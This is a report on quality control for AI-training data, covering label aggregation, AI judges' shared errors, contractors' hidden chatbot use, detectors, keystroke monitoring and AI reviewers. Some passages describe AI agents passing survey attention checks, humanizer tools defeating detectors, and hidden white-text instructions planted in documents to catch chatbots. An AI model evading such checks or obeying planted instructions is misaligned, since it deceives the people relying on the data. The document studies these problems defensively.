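If the answer is unsafe, the probability of these three verdicts is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% of answers that are unsafe gives 0.010. The same calculation for a safe answer is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.077. The answer therefore has only an 11% chance of being unsafe (0.010 out of 0.087), although two of the three raters said it was. Their votes are weak evidence because they wrongly flag 40% and 30% of safe answers.

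Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 crowd labels for each use of an ambiguous word. The method assigned a confident answer to most uses, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

### How shared errors mislead these methods

All of this depends on people making their mistakes separately. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara share a misreading that makes all three wrong on a tenth of the items, and they perform as before on the rest:

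| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 81% | 90% |
| Ben | 72% | 83% |
| Cara | 63% | 74% |

Their accuracy has fallen, but the estimates have stayed level or risen, because shared mistakes look like agreement on the right answer. Copying distorts the estimates even more. If all three are right 80% of the time but Ben copies every answer from Ana, the method puts Ana's and Ben's accuracy at 100% and Cara's at 68%. A vendor relying on those estimates would trust Ben over Cara, even though she answers independently and he doesn't.

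The best recent measurements of shared error come from panels of AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges pick the better answer in 1,133 pairs and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The formula used earlier for several items from one writer gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), so the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one set of answers looked significantly better when every vote was treated as independent, but not when the test allowed for shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) lists 51 items on which all nine judges were wrong, so no weighting of their votes could recover the right answer.

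Newer methods try to model the dependence between judges directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) allows for judges that share prompts or ways of failing. Such a model can give less weight to two judges that always agree, but it cannot tell an error that every judge makes from a correct answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to reveal these errors.

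### Free-form and expert work

Preference labelling and long-answer tasks often have no single right answer to test people against. One solution is to use only clear cases as tests. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that test questions for preference data should have an answer that nearly everyone would give and should look like normal items. They used a reward model to help choose such questions. In experiments on Prolific, these questions revealed more about people's behaviour than ordinary attention checks did.

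A test needs far fewer questions when the questions are clear. If careful people choose the expected answer 95% of the time, a test of ten questions with a pass mark of eight will pass 99% of them and only 5% of people who click at random. If careful people choose it 69% of the time, the test needs about 95 questions to separate the two groups as well. However, clear questions measure effort, not skill, so someone can pass them all and still get the ibuprofen item wrong. If the tests are chosen using a reward model that scores polished answers higher, they may also reward polish.

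Repeated items help to tell slips from settled readings of a rule, and they can also show whether people are making an effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking annotators' answers against their own earlier ones, because careful people may legitimately disagree with an expert. The table is based on the assumption that someone who reads an item carefully will give the same answer when it is repeated, and that someone who doesn't will pick at random.

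| Check | Reads every item | Reads half | Reads none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches an expert on ordinary pairs | 69% | 60% | 50% |
| Matches the expected answer on clear pairs | 95% | 73% | 50% |
| Matches their own earlier answer | 100% | 63% | 50% |

Repeated items separate careful from careless people best here, but real people change their minds on close calls, so the advantage will be smaller in practice. The check is also easy to game, because always choosing the longer answer gives perfect consistency. Someone who misreads the rules the same way every time will also pass. Swapping the order of the two answers when an item repeats at least exposes people who always click on the left.

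For ratings on a scale, *AGORA* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge is and uses scores on one quality, such as accuracy, to help interpret scores on another. Dawid and Skene's method needed several times as many items to do equally well. Across 100 randomly assembled panels of AI judges, *AGORA* matched human ratings better than the standard ways of combining scores, but any bias that all the judges share remains in its results.

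The number of faults nobody found is often the hardest thing to measure in expert work. Two experts can estimate it by looking for faults separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. If one expert finds 20 real faults, the other finds 16, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 16 / 8, or 40. Together they found 28, so about 12 remain.

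Shared blind spots also make this estimate too low. Take the reviewers who catch 95% of easy errors and 25% of hard ones. Out of 100 errors, each finds 60, and about 48 are on both lists, so together they find 72. The estimated total is 75, which suggests that three errors are missing when 28 are. A vendor should treat the estimate as a minimum and choose experts with different training.

Planting faults also works for long answers, because the vendor only needs to know that a particular fault is there. It can take an answer that specialists have verified, delete a warning about the kidneys and see whether reviewers notice. It can also remove one requirement from a grading list.

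### Acting on the results

Scores for individual reviewers are much less reliable than scores for a whole tier. If 20 reviewers all catch exactly 60% of errors and each is tested on 20 planted errors, the best will typically score about 80% and the worst about 40% by luck alone. A vendor that promotes the first and dismisses the second is mistaking luck for skill. It should use the pooled rate to judge the tier, and test low scorers further before deciding anything about them.

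The same uncertainty affects bonuses. In Liu and colleagues' model of self-consistency checks and pay, extra checks help more when the bonus rises in proportion to measured quality than when it depends on a single pass mark. Quadrupling the checks cuts the company's remaining loss from not seeing people's effort to about a quarter of its earlier size under the proportional bonus, but only to about half under the pass mark.

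Checking whether a fix worked takes a larger audit than finding the problem. To have an 80% chance of confirming that retraining cut the error rate from 5% to 3%, a vendor needs to audit about 1,500 items from before the retraining and 1,500 from after it. Vendors with smaller audits can pool the results of several batches, as long as they keep the sampling method, the instructions to auditors and the mix of tasks the same.

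## Handling contractors' own use of AI

Auditors can confirm that a label is right, but not that a person chose it. If a writer pastes two answers about ibuprofen into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the label may be correct, but the AI company learns nothing from it about what people prefer and has paid much more than it would have by asking the chatbot directly.

Contractors who copy a chatbot's verdicts also bring its biases into the data. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the more flattering answer about 80% of the time, while people split evenly. If 30% of labels came from a chatbot with that bias and the rest from people, the data would favor the more flattering answer about 59% of the time instead of 50%.

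Written answers show the same effect. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people on two crowd platforms about drones and logged what they copied and pasted. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, suspected AI users wrote a median of 31 words covering four themes, while everyone else wrote 12 words on one theme. Yet the suspected AI answers were more alike, and only 11% of them asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the others. A company that based its privacy rules on those answers would underestimate how many people want deletion.

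Fluent text can also hide careless work. Raters found the suspected AI answers more polished and detailed, but only 67% of the people who submitted them passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them. A contractor who did this with preference labels would attach a sensible justification to a random choice, and a reviewer who skimmed the justification would approve the label.

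When a writer and a reviewer both consult AI, the reviewer may repeat the writer's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes a dataset in which 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random errors. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

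If a writer's chatbot and a reviewer's chatbot each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in models' written verdicts, which would double that to 8% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8). Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much. When the researchers read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

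### How common it is

The published measurements come from crowd platforms, online surveys and scientific peer review, not from the vendors that supply AI companies.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, and received 46 usable summaries from 44 people. They trained a classifier to recognise AI text, using summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It rated 21 of the 46 (46%) as more likely AI than human, and 15 (33%) as AI with at least 98% probability, which gives the often-quoted range of 33–46%. Because there were so few summaries, the margins of error on these two figures together run from 20% to 61%. The task was also unusually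 tempting to hand to AI, because workers could paste the instructions straight into ChatGPT.

A few weeks later, the team repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform designed for researchers, and again estimated AI use at about a third (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*).

The drone survey, from July and August 2025, found a much wider gap between platforms. Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, based on repeated copying and pasting or the person's own admission. But 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few organised groups may account for much of the higher figure.

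Expert volunteers use AI against the rules too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, caught about 1–2% of all their peer reviewers using AI when they were not allowed to.

AI agents that complete whole surveys by themselves pose a separate risk. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than maintaining a credible account on a platform that tracks identities and devices. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it.

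A study funded by Prolific supports their view. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as AI-completed, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In earlier tests, Prolific's detection tool had recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood noted that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the tool. Still, both findings can be true, because agents can pass the checks even if few people seem to be using them.

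None of these rates transfers directly to a vendor's workforce. Contractors earn more than survey participants and have more to lose, but an hour-long writing task gives them more reason to use a chatbot. A vendor that hasn't measured its own rate should plan for anything from a few per cent to a third.

### The dismissals on OpenAI projects

Cox's article in 404 Media on 22 September 2026 gives the fullest account of how a large project enforces a ban on AI use. Cox interviewed three contractors about OpenAI projects, two of whom worked through Mercor. One contractor described constant dismissals for AI use and said that among thousands of contractors "there are tons that have been caught". A second also knew of dismissals.

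One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said, "I just needed a little boost," and added that the job had brought no joy or sense of contributing to society.

The ban on AI covers reviewers' own feedback and comments, and it includes AI translation and the writing assistant Grammarly. One document also forbids reviewers from using GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, or any other detection tool, because such tools "are not reliable".

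Reviewers have to recognise AI work by eye. They look for a combination of repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many dashes, and suspiciously fast work. They don't tell writers their reasons, because writers could then learn what to hide. One contractor said that when contractors ask one another in Slack whether an example is AI, the answer is usually yes, though these answers are only suspicions and may be wrong.

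Mercor told Cox that it hires people for their expertise and judgement, that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using large language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in tools and systems to detect misuse. Mercor did not explain in its statement what counts as confirmed AI use, when it removes people, or whether they can respond first.

A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate the output of AI models, according to Tangermann in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*.

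### How often an accusation is right

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written items and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. How far a vendor can trust a flag depends on how much of the work is AI-written. In a batch of 1,000 items:

| AI-written share | AI items flagged | Human items flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |

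If dismissals deter most contractors from using AI and AI use falls from 30% to 5%, more than half of the detector's flags will then be false. A vendor that judges the detector by its early successes won't notice the change.

Reducing false flags makes a detector's flags far more reliable than catching more AI-written items does. If 5% of items were AI-written, a detector that caught all of them but also flagged 5% of human-written items would be right about 51% of the items it flagged. A detector that caught only 80% of them but flagged just 1% of human-written items would be right about 81%.

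It also helps to look at several items from each writer, so OpenAI's reviewers have good reason to judge the pattern across items. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use shows in patterns across a person's full set of answers. Suppose 50 of a vendor's 1,000 writers use AI on half their items, and the vendor investigates anyone with at least five flags in 20 items. If the detector's errors are independent, the vendor will investigate about 48 of the 50 AI users and only two or three of the 950 honest writers.

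But a detector may repeatedly flag the same honest writer. If its 5% false-flag rate arose because it always flagged the style of one honest writer in 20, the rule would pick out about 48 honest writers along with the 48 AI users. Checking more items from the same people would not separate the two groups.

### How well detectors and people recognise AI text

Recent tests of GPTZero and Pangram, another commercial detector, show that both recognise fully AI-written text well, but have trouble with human text that AI has edited. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested them on scientific peer reviews. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used the abstracts of published papers. The table shows the share of texts flagged:

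| Text | Test | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from before ChatGPT | Saha and colleagues | 0% | 1% |
| | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Human, then polished by AI | Saha and colleagues | 3% | 3% |
| | Karr and colleagues | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| Written entirely by AI | Saha and colleagues | 98% | 96% |
| | Karr and colleagues | 97% | 84–85% |

The results for polished text differ partly because the studies gave the AI different instructions and counted flags differently. Saha and colleagues told the AI to preserve the content, and counted a polished review as flagged only if the detector called it "AI" rather than "Mixed". Karr and colleagues asked for a freer rewrite and counted any score above one half. A vendor must also decide which verdicts to treat as flags. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-flag rate rose about tenfold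 when the count included "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts.

Software known as a humanizer disguises AI text, which changes the detectors' results again. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI rewrites through a commercial humanizer, the detectors flagged only 2–4% of them. Saha and colleagues disguised AI reviews by paraphrasing them, and the detectors still labelled 87–93% "AI" or "Mixed". A vendor can't rely on either figure because it can't know which tool its contractors will use. In the worst case, a writer who has AI tidy up their own answer is more likely to be dismissed than one who generates the whole answer and disguises it.

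Some people can detect AI writing very accurately. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether articles of up to 1,000 words were written by people or AI. The majority vote of five freelancers who often used AI for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Four who rarely or never used it for writing caught 57% of AI articles but also wrongly flagged about 52% of human ones. This was barely better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

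These results suggest that OpenAI's rule removes one unreliable judge but may leave another. A vendor can test reviewers on texts of known origin and give suspicious items only to those who do well. It should still ask several of them about each item, because a new model can fool even a good judge. One of the five experts missed all 30 disguised articles from a newer model, while the group's majority vote caught every one. At the study's rate of $2 per judgement, five opinions cost $10, which is reasonable before taking away someone's job but too much for every item.

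AI use is harder to detect in short answers, because most detectors are meant for long texts and a two-sentence justification for a preference label gives software and people little evidence.

### Finding copied labels without any text

A click on A or B has no writing style that could reveal a chatbot's use. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for what a writer adds beyond a chatbot's answer. The vendor first has a chatbot label the items. Among items the chatbot gave the same label, the method then checks whether two writers' answers to the same item match more often than their answers to two unrelated items.

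Suppose the chatbot chose A on every item in a group, A is really better on 60% of them, and careful people are right 80% of the time. Two careful people will agree 68% of the time when they judge the same item, but only 51% of the time if the vendor compares their judgments of two different items. The 17-point difference comes from what they noticed in the answers they judged. A writer who copies the chatbot says A every time and matches a careful colleague 56% of the time in both comparisons, so the difference is zero, as it is for someone who clicks at random.

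With 100 items, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so a vendor needs several hundred items from each writer before drawing conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats, and it was the most consistent of the methods they compared. The method works best when the vendor and the cheats use similar chatbots, and is much less reliable against someone who forms an opinion and then deliberately blends it with the chatbot's.

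### Recording keystrokes and screens

Monitoring can show how people entered their text. Xu and Malkin's main signal of AI use was that a person had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. Another was pasting something for every open question. One participant pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's website, then deleted those words before submitting.

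A single paste is weak evidence of AI use. In the drone survey, 31% of people copied or pasted at least once. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% did so on a page with an open question, and some of them may have been moving their own notes. Switching between browser tabs was even weaker evidence, since people leave a page for many reasons. Suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of ten minutes compared with six, although the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers who treat fast work as a sign of AI may therefore suspect the wrong people.

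Keystroke logs also miss anyone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it in. This could save time on long answers, though Xu and Malkin thought it would save none in a short survey. Retyping a 300-word example answer takes about ten minutes at 30 words a minute, while writing one without AI might take an hour. In February 2026 tests of AI agents, Perplexity's pasted its answers, while Claude's filled in the boxes without producing any of the keyboard signals of normal typing.

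Screen monitoring catches more AI use, but it misses use on a second device. Insightful, which sells the time-tracking software Mercor requires, advertises that it saves Mercor up to $9 million a week by preventing payment for work nobody did. That figure doesn't measure AI use.

Recording screens also creates sensitive data. Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits after a breach exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that plaintiffs also allege Mercor shared monitoring data with clients. Mercor said it "strongly" disputes the claims. A vendor can reduce the risk by logging only activity in its own task window, telling contractors what it records, and deleting the logs after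 the appeal period.

### Designing tasks that discourage AI use

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this in the second part of their Prolific study, which divided 720 workers among nine versions of the summary task. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 24.0% when the instructions directly told people not to use AI. It fell to about 16% when the team also disabled pasting or showed the abstract as an image. Showing the abstract as an image is probably less effective now, because today's chatbots can read images.

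Making AI harder to use can backfire. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, and 29% gave unusable answers, such as "yes" to an open question. At least 27% still seemed to use AI. Blocking paste also removes the best evidence of who used AI.

A clear request for human answers stops some AI agents from completing a survey. Xu and Malkin ran each of three commercial agents 30 times on a version of the survey that asked for human answers only. Claude and Gemini never completed it, and Perplexity completed it seven times. Gemini had also refused every other version, so the request may not be why it refused this one. Newer agents may behave differently, and the request won't stop a contractor who pastes text into a chatbot.

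Open-ended questions can reveal AI use that ordinary attention checks miss. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the others did. Such answers can help decide whom to check, but honest people can give them too.

Hidden instructions can provide much stronger evidence. Saha and colleagues describe how the organisers of ICML 2026 put white text in the papers they sent out, with an instruction to include a particular signal in the review. A reviewer wouldn't see the text, but a chatbot given the file would read it. An honest reviewer would rarely produce the signal by accident. If a hidden instruction caught only half of AI-written items but wrongly flagged one human-written item in 1,000, 96% of the flagged items would be AI-written, even if only 5%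 of all items were. This method stops working once contractors learn to remove the hidden text. Vendors must also make sure that screen readers skip the text, or they may wrongly accuse blind contractors.

### Checking before dismissing anyone

Repeated checks will eventually flag some honest writers, and some are at higher risk than others. Karr and colleagues found that detectors gave higher scores to text with longer, more academic words, and they warn that people who use AI to translate or correct their English may be wrongly punished.

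They recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the contractor's own explanation, but they did not test how well these work. An interviewer could ask a contractor who wrote an example answer where they checked a drug interaction and why they left out another warning. A contractor who labeled preferences could judge a few similar pairs during the interview. The interview should take place soon after the work, because contractors won't remember every five-minute task.

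Interviews don't have to be perfect to be useful. In the batch with 5% AI-written items, the detector flagged 40 AI items and 48 human ones. Suppose 90% of people who used AI can't explain their work, and neither can 10% of honest writers, who may be nervous or forgetful. After the interviews, about 36 AI items and five human items would still look suspicious, so 88% of the remaining accusations would be right, up from 46%. If each interview took 15 minutes, checking all 88 flags would take 22 hours.

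The safeguards for appeals apply here too. Someone other than the accusing reviewer should conduct the interview, and the vendor should keep paying the contractor until it decides. The interviewer can ask open questions about the work without revealing which clue led to the interview, so a fair hearing is possible under OpenAI's secrecy rule. The vendor should record the accusations it withdraws as well as those it confirms, because otherwise it can't estimate its rate of false accusations.

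### Allowing some uses

AI help can improve the work. In the Prolific study, summaries the classifier judged to be AI-written kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for human ones. Directly asking people not to use AI lowered this measure by 6.2% among the summaries that still looked human. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all AI use as cheating. But the AI summaries resembled one another much more than the human ones did, and keeping key terms doesn't guarantee that a summary is accurate.

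Whether help is acceptable depends on what the AI company is buying. One reasonable division is:

| Work | AI help to allow | What the contractor does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | None | Makes the choice and explains it |
| Example answer | Finding sources, correcting language | Decides what to say and checks the facts |
| Grading list | Suggesting additions to a finished first draft | Writes the draft and judges each suggestion |
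| Reviewer's comment | Translation and grammar | Finds the fault and decides what to change |

A rule that allows only polishing is hard to enforce with a detector, because detectors sometimes misclassify polished text as fully AI-written. Polishing can also turn into writing. Saha and colleagues found that a chatbot may add new content if the user uploads the paper under review or forgets to tell it to keep the content the same.

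A vendor can avoid both problems by building the permitted tool into its own task page, with a fixed instruction to correct only the language. The software can save the text before and after each correction, so a reviewer can see what the AI changed. A built-in tool also keeps private material in one place, whereas a contractor who pastes a real user's conversation into an outside chatbot may be sending it to another company.

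Disclosure alone will miss a lot of AI use. In the Prolific study, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. In the drone survey, none of the 150 people on Prolific admitted using AI, although Xu and Malkin had promised participants that their answers wouldn't affect their pay. Contractors who expect to lose their jobs for admitting AI use have even less reason to disclose it.

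If the vendor allows disclosed AI use, it can test whether the help is worth having by randomly assigning similar tasks to writers with and without the tool, then having auditors judge the results without knowing which is which. The auditors should also compare the answers as a group, because 1,000 good answers that all sound like the same chatbot would each pass an individual audit.

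## Using AI models as reviewers

A vendor can forbid contractors to use AI and still use AI to check their work. People have time to review only some items closely, but a model can check every one. How many errors this removes depends on which errors the model misses and how people use its results.

### Where the model sits in the pipeline

Companies use AI reviewers in four main ways:

| Arrangement | What the model receives | What it returns | What people still do |
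|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before review | The item and the instructions | A verdict, often with a confidence score | Review items the model flags or is unsure about |
| Writing critiques for the reviewer | The question and the answer | Comments attached to quoted passages | Decide which comments are right and change the item |
| Grading the reviewer | The item, the reviewer's feedback and the instructions | Places where the three conflict | Investigate the conflicts |
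| Replacing a tier | The item, its label and the guidelines | A final decision to keep or change the label | Audit a sample |

Screening can help writers as well as reviewers. Toloka, a data vendor, uses a model that sends its assessment directly to the writer, along with questions that guide the writer towards the error without naming it. This spreads advice, including any wrong advice, faster than human reviewers could.

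Other systems use the model's confidence to decide which items people see. *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested this on 272 pieces of data that a model had extracted for research reviews. The software accepted 116 automatically, sent 154 to people and rejected two. This took a third less effort than having people check everything. The automatically accepted entries were 95.7% accurate, and the whole set was 98.2% accurate. Both figures imply about five wrong entries, so the calculation counts no human mistakes in the entries people checked.

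The use of models to grade reviewers is less well documented. Sacra's *Rubric-Based QC Drives 85% Accuracy* draws on an interview with an operations lead at Scale AI. The team gave a model the submission, the reviewer's feedback, the instructions and the specification, and asked where they conflicted. The lead, who is the only source for these figures, said accuracy rose from roughly 40% to about 85% after the team replaced a single pass-or-fail question with 25 to 30 specific ones.

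Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* describes AI agents that check every task before delivery for truthfulness, consistency and adherence to instructions. The agents must match expert human reviewers before the company uses them. For PhD-level questions, several models debate whether an expert's answer and reasoning are correct, and human reviewers also take part in the process. Vendors can test AI reviewers with the same seeded items they use for human reviewers.

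### OpenAI's critic study

The best-known test of AI critiques is now more than two years old. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written.

To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned from the rankings, and CriticGPT learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The planted bugs made ranking easier because contractors knew what a good critique had to mention.

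For comparison, contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT reviewed code without AI help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' 63% of the time. The contractors had made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

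The models also reported more trivial and invented problems than people did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but contained more false claims, and the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques instead of starting from scratch, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than people working unaided. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they could catch little of what the model had missed.

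The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time.

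The critic clearly directed people to errors that a second opinion would often have missed. But people reviewed only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so 24% is not the error rate of the "flawless" data as a whole. Some reviewers may also have deferred to a persuasive critique. The team did not train a chatbot on the corrected data to see whether it improved.

### What newer models miss

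Models that have to decide whether work is acceptable, rather than find faults as CriticGPT did, often approve too much. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and compared some of the verdicts with those of human experts. Most models accepted more than 96% of valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a model with rates of 96% and 25% would be right slightly less often than one that approved everything.

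Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones. A majority vote of all 14 models rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments. Rejecting any comment that at least four models rejected raised that share to 30.9%, but it also removed 4.5% of valid comments.

These models are no longer the strongest available, and AI judges err in different directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, three of four AI judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. One of them made 14 or 20 misses for every false flag, depending on the prompt, and about five when the prompt included examples. The fourth judge, ChatGPT, made more false flags than misses. A vendor therefore has to measure both kinds of error for the model and prompt it uses.

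Stronger AI judges still make avoidable mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped the order of two answers and counted how often the verdict changed. The smallest model changed 32% of its verdicts, and a much more accurate one changed 14.7%. Running each comparison in both orders reveals these cases, which a person can then decide.

AI grading also narrows the gap between good and bad writers' scores. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A writer who is right 95% of the time would score 87%, and one who is right half the time would score 60%. The scores are too low for writers above 75% accuracy and too high for those below it, so a vendor should correct them before using them to set pay.

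Even correct findings from an AI reviewer don't help if nobody acts on them. The AI judge in *Catching One in Five* checked 220 conversations with an automated agent that took food and drink orders. It wrote 125 notes about suspected faults, and 114 of them were about order confirmations or the contents of the basket. The judge's grading list had no heading for such faults, so it put 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The software that passed or failed each conversation didn't use the judge's grades, and all 220 conversations passed.

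Results are better when a model can look things up and people handle the items it is unsure about. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) built a fact-checking model that searched the web. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, took the most common verdict, and used how often the runs agreed as a measure of confidence. The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the crowdworkers were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%.

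Giving people just those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on a new batch.

### What people do with AI suggestions

People who check a model's work tend to catch obvious slips and miss errors that take knowledge to recognise. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as an AI system's output, but the researchers had chosen them. People caught 82% of figures with spelling mistakes such as swapped digits, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count. Only 21% of people accepted one figure that was correct but took technical knowledge to recognise as correct.

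A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures overall. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy changed little. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without them.

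A model's suggestions can pull human labels towards its own when the task involves interpretation. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 81–87% of them. All five people chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

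GPT-4's suggestions saved people no time but made them more confident. They also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1, a standard accuracy measure, was 0.47 against the independent human labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Some suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked, so the change may not all be error. But a vendor that reported the 0.79 would be scoring GPT-4 against labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

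The DeepMind team tested nine ways of presenting its model's work to people checking sentences the model had low confidence in. The most useful was showing the search results and quotations without the model's reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, close to the 61.5% people managed without help. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the model was right but significantly lowered it when the model was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments had no clear effect.

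Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence. But after the crowdworkers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no assistance. A vendor should therefore keep testing its assistant against unaided reviewers.

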